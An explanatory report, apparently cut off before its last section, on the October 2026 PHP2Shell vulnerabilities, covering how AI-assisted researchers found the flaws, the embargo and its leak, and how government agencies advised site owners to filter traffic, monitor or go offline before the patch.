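# Government emergency responses to the October 2026 PHP vulnerabilities

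## The two PHP flaws and why governments were exposed

PHP is a free programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. On 20 October 2026, details of two critical PHP flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked two days before the planned announcement and before a patch was available. The PHP project brought its fix forward to 21 October. Cybersecurity agencies told organisations to update immediately or take their websites offline, and several governments took down their own sites as a precaution, as AsiaOne reported in *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

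### What PHP does

PHP dates from the early 1990s, when the letters stood for "Personal Home Page", and it still does much the same job. When a resident opens a town council's page of refuse collection days, the browser sends a request to the council's server. A web server program, often Apache, receives the request and passes it to PHP, which runs the website's own code. That code looks up the collection days in a database and puts them into the council's standard layout, and the server sends the finished page back to the browser. The PHP process that handled the request, known as a worker, then cleans up and takes the next request, which may come from someone else.

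Few organisations write all of that website code themselves. Many start from a ready-made system, and *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) named four that run on PHP: WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento. The first three are general publishing systems, and Magento is for online shops. The makers of WordPress can fix flaws in their own code, but they can do very little about a flaw in PHP, which every custom-built PHP site also depends on. According to The Hacker News, this meant a site was exposed even when its own code was secure.

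### The two flaws

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the two flaws as CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Researchers at Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had reported them privately. The PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language, published the plainest description, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), on the day of the patch.

CVE-2026-109618 is a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. PHP limits how much memory each request can use, so that one request can't use up what the rest of the server needs, and it stops any request that reaches the limit. If PHP stops a request while setting up internal data, it can leave that data incomplete and later use it as if it were complete, which corrupts memory. An attacker who can control the corruption can run commands of their choice on the server over the network, which is called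 remote code execution.

CVE-2026-109619 involves a fatal error, which ends the request being processed. If the error happens at the wrong point, it can leave PHP's internal records pointing to memory that belonged to that request. A later request to the same worker could then use that memory after PHP had freed it. The foundation said that this could crash the worker, and that one researcher had used it to run code on a real application.

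Both flaws are in PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses. The foundation said this is why they were so serious, and why they were hard to fix without slowing PHP down or breaking software that depends on it.

An attacker did not need an account on the site. On the most exposed servers, the out-of-memory attack worked before any of the website's own code had run, including the login page and most security plug-ins.

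Another danger was that an attacker might read a server's memory without taking the server over. *PHP2Shell*, the write-up by the security company Wiz (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), warned that this memory may hold passwords, login tokens, keys and certificates, some of them from other people's requests. It likened the leak to Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that let outsiders read the memory of servers running a widely used encryption library. A patch stops further leaks, but a stolen key still works until its owner replaces it.

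A server's risk depended partly on how it ran PHP. The setup most at risk was mod_php, which loads PHP inside the Apache web server. The foundation said researchers had achieved full remote code execution on mod_php with default settings. *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) relayed the PHP team's warning that every installation serving web requests was affected, including those using PHP-FPM, a common alternative that runs PHP as a separate service.

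Accounts of PHP-FPM's exposure differ slightly. The foundation said that researchers had confirmed code execution on PHP-FPM too, through code in particular applications. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, put PHP-FPM in scope but "without a complete exploit". Daubois was probably referring to the attack that needs no help from the website's code, and the foundation to attacks that do. Either way, IT departments had a reason to patch servers running mod_php first, but servers running PHP-FPM were not safe to leave unpatched.

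Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry standard, which rates anything from 9 upwards as critical. According to Daubois, the rumoured score had been 10. The score measures how much harm a flaw could do on an affected server, not how many servers are affected. Flaws that score above 9 are common, and governments do not normally close their websites over them. PHP2Shell was different because it affected so many servers and because most of a day passed between the leak and the patch.

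The PHP project released the patch as four new versions, 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, one for each branch of the language it maintains. The fixes came out at 13:30 UTC on 21 October, according to an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, quoted in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026). The PHP team said that there was no complete substitute for updating, so a filter or a changed setting could only reduce the risk. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the October patch was incomplete, and the project issued further security releases on 19 November.

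### How much of the web was exposed

Several figures went round in the first two days. They look like rival estimates of one quantity, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | Tzadik and colleagues | Share of all websites that run on PHP, whatever the version |
| About 75 per cent | The web technology tracker W3Techs, in AsiaOne | Share running on PHP among websites whose programming language W3Techs can identify |
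| "Last decade", back to PHP 5.4 | Tzadik and colleagues | Age of the PHP versions with at least one of the flaws |
| "Last 20 years" | Tiffany Farriss of the Drupal Association, in AsiaOne | Age of the vulnerable PHP versions, in a looser statement to the press |
| 1.5 million of 2.6 million | The internet-scanning firm Censys, in AsiaOne | Hosts reporting a PHP version with no fix, among hosts that report a version |

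The two percentages are compatible because W3Techs reports a share of the sites whose language it can identify, while the other figure is a share of all sites. Both measure how widely PHP is used. Before the patch, they also approximated the share of sites with the flaws, since practically every version of PHP had them. Nobody knew how many sites an attacker could have taken over, a number that depended on each server's setup and any filter in front of it.

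Wiz's "last decade" is an imprecise age for the flaws, because its own starting point, PHP 5.4, came out in 2012. Twenty years would reach back to 2006, well before that version. Daubois listed everything below 8.2.35 as affected, along with the unpatched releases of the three newer branches, and set no lower limit. The disagreement made almost no difference to site owners, because any version old enough to fall between the two claims had gone without updates for more than ten years and there were plenty of other reasons to replace it.

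The Censys figure, about 58 per cent, is the most important because it covers the servers that the patch could not help. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, these servers run PHP 8.1 or older. Those versions are end-of-life, meaning that the PHP project no longer updates them, and it released no fix for them.

The 58 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how much of the web lacked a fix. It counts hosts, which are machines on the internet, and one host may carry a single website or several hundred. Many administrators also set their servers to hide the PHP version. It seems plausible that careful administrators do this more often, which would make the hosts that Censys could read worse maintained than average. Some servers without an official fix may also have had another one available. Companies that distribute the Linux operating system often repair the older PHP they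 supply without changing its version number, and Krebs noted that Ubuntu had released its own updated PHP packages. The figures therefore do not show that two-fifths of the web (58 per cent of 70 per cent) was beyond repair. But even if the true share were half of what Censys found, hundreds of thousands of servers would have had no official patch to install on 21 October.

### Why public bodies had particular trouble

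None of these figures separates governments from other server owners. The Censys tracker sorts servers by country, network and PHP version, not by type of owner. The argument that public bodies were exposed therefore rests on how they tend to run websites. That pattern is familiar, but it is weaker evidence than a count would be.

Sites running end-of-life versions of PHP are harder to repair. Updating within a branch, say from 8.4.26 to 8.4.27, normally takes minutes. Moving from PHP 7.4 to any of the repaired versions takes longer, because newer branches drop or change features that older website code relies on, and somebody has to find and rewrite the parts that break. A department whose permit-application site dates from a contract signed eight years ago may have nobody on hand who can do that, and may need to go through procurement to find someone. Until the work is finished, the department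 must either leave the site up with a known hole in it or switch it off. An organisation could be in this position without being especially negligent, since PHP 8.1 had only left support at the end of 2025.

Another difficulty was finding out which systems ran PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed. A government has more places to look than most operators, because over the years ministries, councils, schools and public inquiries set up sites for campaigns or consultations and leave them running after the work ends and the officials who commissioned them change jobs. Even if such a site holds nothing secret, it can carry an official address that people trust, and it may share a machine or a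 password with something more important. Tzadik and colleagues made a related comparison with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a logging component buried so deeply in other software that organisations struggled to work out where they had it.

An outside contractor that hosts the sites of fifty councils can patch them all in an evening if it is competent, but if it is slow, all fifty stay exposed and the councils can do little except call it. Specialists cited by AsiaOne were worried about shared hosting, where many customers' sites sit on one machine, and saw higher risks for small organisations with limited technical resources. That description fits small municipalities about as well as small businesses. It can also be unclear who is responsible for security. Drupal's *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026) reminded site owners that they were responsible for the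 security of their hosting platform. Drupal also markets itself to governments, and some of its public-sector users may well have assumed that the hosting company, or the web agency that built the site, was handling this.

The flaws were more serious for public bodies than for private blogs because of the data behind their websites. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in a statement that Rijo quoted, warned that flaws like these often give "a direct path to the server's file system or database". A public body's database may contain benefit claims or the home addresses of people legally required to fill in a form.

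### Advice and orders

A national cybersecurity agency has fairly limited means of responding, because in most cases it does not run the vulnerable websites and cannot patch them. It can publish advice to everyone, and it can telephone the most important organisations and tell them in confidence what it has learned.

The first official texts of 21 October were advice, which companies could ignore without breaking any rule. The NSA recommended that organisations unable to update at once take the affected system offline until they could fix it. CERT-EU made a milder and narrower request, asking them to "consider isolating" internet-facing applications.

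In some countries the cybersecurity agency can also give orders, usually to the government's own departments and seldom to anyone else. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date. Many state governments, cities and private firms also follow the catalogue, but CISA cannot compel them to. Where no such power exists, a site's owner decides whether to take it down. The owner may be a ministry, a city council or, for its own home page, the cybersecurity agency.

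## What governments knew before the flaws became public

The White House has said it learned of the PHP flaws on Friday 16 October 2026, four days before they leaked. By then the PHP project had known for more than nine weeks that attackers could use at least one of them to take over a server. British officials also knew before the public did, but reports of a minister's statement to Parliament give no date. Much less information is available about other countries.

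### An old bug and new tools

The discovery grew out of a programme that the AI company OpenAI announced on 22 June. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) sets out a plan for security engineers to use the company's models to look for flaws in important open-source software, check the results and help the maintainers fix the flaws. OpenAI invited the security firm Calif to take part. Calif picked PHP and began its audit on 30 July.

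Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because other companies had already examined PHP with AI. The PHP Foundation had helped arrange a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But in 2004, Calif's Stefan Esser had found a way to attack PHP through its memory limit, and had thought the attack too dangerous to publish. According to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), the team asked questions that followed from Esser's work, and by 1 August it had the first piece of an attack on WordPress. It then found two variants that worked reliably against mod_php and PHP-FPM. AsiaOne reported that Calif said it had used a large language model.

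A Calif researcher reported the problem to the PHP team on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, independently according to the PHP Foundation, but Calif was working inside OpenAI's programme, so the two discoveries may have been less separate than that suggests. Wiz reported further ways to attack the flaw on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. Wiz, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had used its own research tool, Wiz Atlas, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its discovery looks more clearly independent.

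The PHP project had some early warning of the flaws, so Wiz's researchers were only partly right to describe them as hidden for more than a decade. Someone reported a related out-of-memory bug in 2020, but it got little attention. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German state body that funds open-source software, paid for an outside audit of PHP. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of what became CVE-2026-109618. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible but could not find one.

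The team drafted several repairs, each with a serious drawback, and could not agree on which to ship. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that officials took no action in 2024. The foundation said the work stalled and restarted over months, which it called "a structural failure". German public money had helped to uncover the problem two years early, but German officials may not have heard about the suspicion, which nobody had confirmed.

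The AI models' main contribution was a working attack. Tzadik and colleagues explained that they had to chain several flaws together and adjust the attack to each target's memory through repeated testing. With the models' help, they could build and adapt attacks on several applications in hours, and they took over test installations of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in. They thought this work was near the limit of what human researchers could do alone. If so, anyone else with comparable models and a reason to look at PHP's memory limit could have built a similar attack, and the PHP team had no way of knowing whether anyone had.

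### How the embargo worked

From August, the finders and the PHP team kept the flaws under embargo, agreeing to keep them secret until a patch was ready. Under an embargo, the finder reports a flaw privately, the maintainers confirm it and write a fix, and everyone agrees on a date to publish. A private report lets the maintainers work on the problem before attackers hear of it, which the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls "a head start".

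The people who can repair the software are told about a flaw first. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, covers reports to software makers and open-source maintainers. As the release date approaches, the maintainers usually tell more people. Companies that package PHP for their own customers get the patch early so that they can release it at the same time. Companies that run web application firewalls, which block requests resembling known attacks, need enough detail to write the filter rules. Wiz thanked Automattic, Akamai, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Cloudflare, Fastly, Google, Imperva, Microsoft, Vercel "and many others" for helping to prepare guidance and protections. Telling more companies protects more websites on the release date but increases the risk of a leak before then.

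National cybersecurity agencies can pass on a warning in confidence, but they do not write the patch. Some belong to intelligence services that also break into computers, which gives a cautious person who finds a flaw a reason to delay telling them. There is no sign that this concern affected when agencies were told about PHP2Shell.

Early notice also has limited practical value. A government that knew on 16 October could have started listing its PHP servers, put technicians on standby and asked its suppliers about filters. But it could not install an unreleased patch, and it could not easily warn several hundred town councils and keep the flaws secret. Switching off a large number of websites would have protected them but led journalists to ask why.

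The PHP team planned to publish on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. Many finders allow 90 days, so the embargo was not unusually long, but it was a long time to leave so many servers vulnerable. The foundation said the repair had been its security staff's top priority since 11 August, and that they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Meanwhile, other reports kept arriving. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It also had to check and discard over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described something the team could not reproduce.

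The catalogue numbers for the two flaws were reserved on 12 October, according to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tracker run by a company that monitors internet scanning. A reserved number gives people covered by an embargo a common label for their drafts, but it contains no technical detail.

### Which governments had notice

The White House has given the clearest date for when it learned of the flaw. In a statement quoted by AsiaOne, it said it was made aware "on Friday", meaning 16 October, six days before the planned release. The leak came the following Tuesday, in the afternoon in Europe and the morning in Washington, so American officials had one full working day, Monday, before the leak.

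It is unclear who told the White House. It was plausibly OpenAI, which according to Krebs took part in both the research and the outreach, or one of the several large American companies that were preparing protections. Other parts of the US government, such as the NSA or CISA, could have heard before the White House did.

The evidence for Britain comes from Liz Lloyd, the minister for space, cyber and regulatory reform, who answered for the government in the House of Lords. Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026), relaying a Sky News report, reports that she said the government had acted before public disclosure and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped security companies prepare patches and other protections for their customers in advance. EconoTimes' *UK Reports 32 Government Services Unavailable Amid PHP Response* (2026), relaying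 the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that she said agencies had a warning before the issue became public.

"Before public disclosure" could mean before the leak on 20 October or before the patch on 21 October. If it means before the patch, departments may have been warned as late as the evening of the 20th, which would have given them very little time. The UK NCSC probably knew before the leak, given the work with security companies, since filter rules for a flaw like this take time to write and test. It is not known whether it learned of the flaw days or weeks ahead. It is also unclear from Lloyd's account how many departments were warned, and whether any councils were.

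Australia's prior knowledge is harder to judge. On the night of 21 October, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, announced that it knew of an outage that might be affecting government sites, including its own. Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted the announcement and the accompanying alert, but neither quotation gives the date the agency learned of the flaws. The wording is consistent with the agency having been caught by surprise, but also with it having known for a week and kept quiet.

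It is unclear whether Canada, New Zealand or any EU member state had advance notice. Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States and Britain in the Five Eyes alliance, so they could easily have heard that way, but this shows only that it was possible. Wiz's acknowledgements don't settle the question, because they name companies but no governments and were never meant to list everyone who knew.

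### The attempt on Amazon's decoy

On Saturday 17 October, the day after the White House heard about the flaws, somebody sent one of Amazon's honeypots what the company later identified as a PHP2Shell attack. Honeypots are decoy servers that security companies set up to look like ordinary machines and record what arrives. They have no real visitors, so any attempt to break in stands out.

CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, described the attempt in a post late on 21 October. The attempt came from an anonymous internet address, which Moses took as a sign of a malicious actor. He did not know how the actor had learned of the flaws, which were still under embargo. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked against a real website.

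The obvious explanation is that someone covered by the embargo told an outsider. By mid-October, those who knew about the flaws included the PHP team, three groups of finders, companies that distribute PHP and much of the firewall industry. The White House had learned of them only the day before, but the timing is not evidence of a connection.

The attacker could have found the problem without a leak. Calif and Wiz found it within about three weeks of each other, and the out-of-memory bug report had been in PHP's files since 2020. The attacker could also have been someone inside the embargo testing an attack without saying so, although the anonymous address makes this less likely. Moses's account does not settle the matter, but independent discovery seems at least as good an explanation as a leak.

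*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) counts the four days from the attempt, on 17 October, to the patch on 21 October. The flaws leaked on a public forum three days after the attempt, so the attacker cannot have learned of them from that leak. No other company has confirmed Amazon's finding, but the two other sets of decoy records could hardly have done so because they start later. The observations in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a security company's report on its own decoys, begin on 20 October, and GreyNoise's figures begin on 21 October.

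It also matters when Amazon recognised the attempt. Michael Tsai (2026), a software developer, quoted the opening of Moses's post on his blog, and it refers to an attempt "dating to" 17 October. That wording would fit Amazon having searched old recordings once it knew what to look for, and AWS was among the companies that Wiz thanked for preparing protections. Amazon could not have warned anybody in time if it made the match only after the leak, but a match that weekend would have given the PHP team a strong argument for releasing early. The team said in its public notice of 20 October that evidence of attacks would make it bring the release forward, which suggests that it either had not heard about the attempt or did not find it convincing.

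### The leak of 20 October

The two catalogue numbers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, after a user called "petecooper" posted them on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and unconnected with the news site The Hacker News. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes the post, which is now deleted. The user wrote that two PHP flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 would become public on 22 October, that they went back to PHP 5 and that an attacker could use them to take over a server.

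The score was too high, but the date of 22 October was probably right. Poireault corrected it to 21 October, citing the PHP team's notice, but the team issued that notice after the leak, having already moved the release forward. Both the foundation's account and Greig's report that the team brought disclosure forward by one day fit an original date of 22 October.

The user later said the leak was an accident and that they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. If so, the information had already spread beyond the people who had agreed to keep it secret, or had at least reached someone without the warning.

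Attackers could learn from the post that there was something worth finding in PHP itself, in code dating back to PHP 5, and that they had about two days before the fix. The post didn't explain how to carry out an attack, but PHP's source code is public, so anyone could start looking. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the numbers were real and that disclosure was due later, which made the rumour hard to ignore.

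Calif had written a proof of concept, code to show that the flaws could be exploited, and mistakenly published a video of it working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation said that this "accelerated development" of other people's versions. The foundation followed several of these through Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

The PHP team could no longer hide that the flaws existed, so it confirmed them in its notice and set the release for 14:00 UTC the next day. The foundation said the team could not publish the patch that evening because it was still packaging the fix. The notice gave attackers official confirmation of the flaws, but watchTowr had already confirmed them. Website owners now knew when to expect the patch and had a more reliable source than a deleted forum post.

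Early on Wednesday, before that hour, the software supplier Chainguard published prebuilt copies of PHP containing the fix. In *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, Gooding (2026) reported the foundation's accusation, and Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. Publishing early protected those customers, but it also let attackers compare the repaired program with the old one and work out what had changed while every other PHP user was still waiting for the fix.

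The times that can be fixed to the minute, or nearly, show how the wait went.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The catalogue numbers begin to circulate | The PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, 21:57 | A decoy receives a request built to put pressure on PHP's memory | OffSeq |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on firewall rules for the flaws | Krebs |
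| 21 October, 08:36 | A scanner calling itself "php2shell-scan" reaches GreyNoise's sensors | GreyNoise |
| 21 October, 13:30 | The PHP project releases the fixes | CERT-EU |
| 21 October, 13:48 | The first of the two catalogue entries becomes public | GreyNoise |

The request at 21:57 came seven hours after the leak. OffSeq's decoys only record incoming traffic and cannot be taken over, so the company could not tell whether the sender had a working attack or was guessing from the rumours.

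## Warnings issued while there was no patch, 20 to 21 October

Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quoted from a short notice of 20 October in which the PHP team asked all PHP users to "prepare now" so that they could upgrade as soon as the release came out at 14:00 UTC the next day. The team reserved the right to release it earlier if details of either flaw became public or if it saw evidence that attackers were already using one.

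The team published the severity score of 9.2 but held back what the flaws were and which versions had them. Any detail that helped an owner judge the danger would also have helped an attacker find the bug. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that the team also reminded users that PHP 8.1 and older no longer received updates. Someone running a site on PHP 7.4 could therefore guess on Tuesday night that Wednesday's release would not help them.

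Government IT departments that had heard nothing in advance could now start listing their PHP servers and arranging staff cover. Hosting companies would also have to get the patch to their customers. Laravel, which makes a popular toolkit for building PHP sites, told users of its two hosting services that it was working with the PHP Foundation to add the patched versions to its standard server set-ups. Laravel also had to plan for a security release of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on web servers. The makers of Node.js had announced it for the same Wednesday but had not confirmed a time.

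The hour, 14:00 UTC, fell within the working day in Washington (10:00) and London (15:00), but at night in Tokyo (23:00) and Canberra (01:00 on Thursday). An Australian department had to have technicians patch in the middle of the night, leave its sites unpatched until morning, or disconnect them.

### What the agencies advised

CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), numbered 2026-018, was one of the earliest official warnings. It is timed 20:33 on 20 October, with no time zone. The time is probably UTC, which would be almost 17 hours before the patch. The advisory cites a watchTowr post on X that was published at 18:26 UTC, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. If 20:33 were Brussels time, CERT-EU would have published its advisory only seven minutes after that post.

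More warnings followed overnight. Greig counted warnings from dozens of government agencies and named the European Union, Germany, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Germany's warning came from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Japan's was a post on X by the Tokyo police's cybersecurity account, made at 10:06 UTC according to the post's ID number. Greig did not name Canada, but the list is too incomplete to show whether the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had issued a warning.

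The table compares the advice of CERT-EU, the UK NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which issues public guidance through its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC).

| Agency | Time (UTC) | Steps, in order | Going offline | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU | 20 October, probably 20:33 | Identify PHP applications; prepare to patch them as soon as fixed versions appear | Consider isolating internet-facing applications where immediate patching is not feasible | No mention |
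| UK NCSC, first version | Before the patch | Identify systems running any version of PHP, internet-facing ones first; monitor those for malicious activity; follow PHP's official guidance | Consider taking a system offline where immediate remediation is not feasible, until it can be fully mitigated | Asked owners to look for malicious activity |
| ASD, through the ACSC | 21 October, about 03:56 for ASD's post on X | Identify PHP systems; prepare to apply patches; monitor applications for malicious activity | Not among the steps that Reuters listed | "Not aware of active exploitation" |

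KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*, a Reuters report of 21 October, describes the Australian steps. The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* gives the UK advice.

All three agencies told owners to start by finding their PHP systems, the most useful step available without a patch. Reuters quoted the security company Huntress as warning that a lot of software "doesn't even advertise that it runs PHP under the hood". Wordfence, which makes a security plug-in for WordPress, warned that WordPress's automatic updates would not install the fix, and advised site owners to find out who was responsible for updating PHP. A council that had switched on automatic updates years earlier could easily have assumed it was protected.

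The agencies published little that was not already public, and may have known little more themselves. CERT-EU cited "other leaks" for the danger of remote code execution, and a social media post by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont for its claim that the flaws could affect every version from PHP 5 onwards. The ACSC gave the same range. The deleted forum post had also mentioned PHP 5, so the agencies may have been repeating the original leak at second or third hand. The range turned out to be about right, but officials who saw it in both warnings might have thought that the two agencies had confirmed it independently.

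### Who should have gone offline

CERT-EU and the UK NCSC both attached a condition to their advice on going offline that is hard to apply to the hours before the patch. CERT-EU advised organisations to consider disconnecting if they could not patch immediately. Nobody could patch on the night of 20 October, so the advice, read literally, applied to every owner of a public PHP site. CERT-EU may have meant only the much smaller group of owners who expected to be slow to install the patch once it came out.

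CERT-EU's wording fits both readings. In its summary it suggested isolation "until a fix is available", which only makes sense as advice for the hours before the release. In its recommendations it wrote "until a fix can be applied", which would also cover a department that needed another week to install it. The UK NCSC's phrase, until the system "can be fully mitigated", is closer to the second wording.

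Neither agency's condition gave a clear end point for sites running end-of-life PHP versions. Owners who disconnected an old site on Tuesday night were committing to keep it offline until someone moved it to a newer PHP version or replaced it, and some probably didn't realise this.

News reports made the advice sound firmer. Reuters opened by reporting that organisations unable to apply the fixes "should take affected websites offline", and gave CERT-EU's wording, "should consider", only further down. Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, summarised the agencies' position in a headline as "patch now or take systems offline". Kelly was writing after the release, when owners could choose between the two, but the day before they had no patch to apply.

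Officials could reasonably have read the advice as a reason either to disconnect on Tuesday night or to wait for Wednesday's patch, depending on how cautious they were. This may partly explain why governments that had received much the same warnings behaved so differently.

### Filtering, watching and disconnecting

Without a patch, site owners could filter incoming traffic, watch for signs of an attack, or disconnect their sites. They could also combine these measures, for example by filtering and watching an important service while disconnecting the rest.

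Filtering traffic allowed a site to stay online. Cloudflare, one of the largest providers of web application firewalls, switched on rules for the PHP flaws at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). The rules were on by default, so the customers they covered were protected without their administrators having to do anything. The patch was released 10 hours and 28 minutes later.

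Cloudflare (2026) said its rules used signals from both requests and responses. Checking requests can stop an attack before PHP handles it. If an attack gets past that check, checking responses can still catch data leaked from the server's memory before it reaches the attacker.

Filtering had little downside for most owners, apart from the chance that a hurriedly written rule would block some ordinary visitors. But it protected only sites behind a filter, and an attacker who knew a server's own internet address could sometimes bypass the filter and connect directly. The rules could also block only the kinds of attack their writers knew about. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, wrote on X that the company was updating its protections "as new vectors show up", and called them "a STOPGAP only".

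Cloudflare's rules also started 12 hours after the leak. The company was among those preparing protections under the embargo, so it may have had rules ready earlier. EconoTimes reported that Cloudflare activated them after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws. One plausible reason for waiting is that attackers can test a filter by sending variations of a request and noting which ones it blocks, so a rule activated too early can reveal details of the flaws.

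The UK NCSC and the ACSC both recommended monitoring for signs of attack. Monitoring can shorten an attack if someone sees the signs and disconnects the server before the attacker gets much further, but it does not prevent one. It also preserves a record for later investigation. It takes staff time, in this case overnight.

On 20 October, owners did not know what to look for. CERT-EU stated that no technical details were available. An administrator could look for crashes, unfamiliar files or unexpected outbound connections from the server, but an attacker who only read some memory might cause none of these. Small public bodies also often have nobody watching at night, so the advice to monitor gave a town council with one IT contractor almost no protection.

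Disconnecting a site was the only one of the three that worked without any knowledge of the flaws. If outsiders can't send the server a request, they can't attack it through PHP, whatever the bug is. CERT-EU's version, isolating an application from public networks, was slightly milder than a full shutdown, since staff could still use the application from inside the organisation's network.

Owners could also disconnect a site in a way that left the server exposed. Many publishing systems have a maintenance mode that replaces the site with a "back soon" page, but PHP often produces that page too. On the most exposed servers the attack worked before any of the site's own code ran, so maintenance mode would have taken the site away from the public without protecting the server. Owners had to block traffic before it reached PHP, or serve a plain page without PHP. Disconnection also did not remove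 an intruder who was already inside, or protect a forgotten site that nobody had put on the list.

The main drawback of taking a site offline was the loss of its service. This loss is small for a page of press releases, but it can be serious for a site where people apply for benefits or check flood warnings, and some visitors will have no other way to get what they need. An agency that takes down its own site in an emergency also loses a place to publish advice.

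Disconnecting a site could be reasonable even when nobody knew of a working public attack. Suppose a break-in would be 200 times as bad for a public body as a day offline, counting the investigation, the rebuilding and the harm to people whose data the attacker took. Disconnecting for the day is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a break-in is above 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. For a static information site with no personal data, the ratio might be closer to 5, and the chance would have to be above 20 per cent. These ratios are only illustrations, and nobody that night could have estimated the probability reliably. But the example suggests that the sensible choice varied from site to site, and that a single rule for a whole government would be too strict for some sites or too lax for others.

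Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security firm Detectify, told Greig that attackers were already listing servers that reported running PHP, sorted by version, and would compare the old code with the new as soon as the fix was released. Greig added that with AI most attackers could produce a working exploit in under an hour. If that is right, unpatched sites were probably in more danger in the hours just after the release than the night before. An owner who disconnected on Tuesday and reconnected at 14:00 on Wednesday without updating would have been exposed during those hours.

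### Reports of attacks

On 21 October, Reuters quoted the ACSC as saying it was "currently not aware of active exploitation related to these vulnerabilities", and Knecht as saying "We are seeing early attacks emerging". Both statements could have been true, because the ACSC said only that it was not aware of any exploitation.

Timing may be part of the explanation. The ID numbers of the posts on X date ASD's to 03:56 UTC and Knecht's to 07:43. If the ACSC wrote its sentence at about the time of ASD's post, Knecht had not yet spoken publicly. But Cloudflare had seen suspicious traffic by 03:02, so the attempts had started before either post.

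Cloudflare and the ACSC also learn of attacks in different ways. Cloudflare filters requests to a very large number of websites, so it can see a new kind of attack within minutes. A national agency gets much of its information from organisations that report trouble, and few website owners would have recognised this attack on its first morning. The ACSC's "not aware" described only what it had heard, and owners should not have taken it as an assurance that no attacks were happening.

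The two may also have meant different things by an attack. EconoTimes noted that Cloudflare described traffic directed at the flaws but did not establish that anyone had broken into a customer's site. Jake Knott, watchTowr's head of threat intelligence, told Greig that people were trying out various attack tools written with the help of AI, and that "nobody has been successful to date". The US agency CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation, so exploitation had begun by its standard, but someone who counts only successful break-ins could honestly have said they knew of none.

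Reports also conflicted on whether attackers had a working exploit. Kelly reported that someone had published one online that week, and gave its name as PHP2Shell. The better evidence is against this. Calif's video showed a real attack but did not provide code that others could run, and according to EconoTimes, the PHP team had not observed a working exploit in public use when it released the fixes. Someone could still have had one and kept it private.

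Chainguard published the fix early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports of exploits. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports did not hold up and that publishing early was the wrong decision. Neither the PHP team nor watchTowr knew of an attack that had worked, which supports Barnes's claim about the reports.

The agencies would have had better grounds for recommending disconnection if they had known on the night of 20 October about the attempt on Amazon's decoy.

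### The release and the check for intruders

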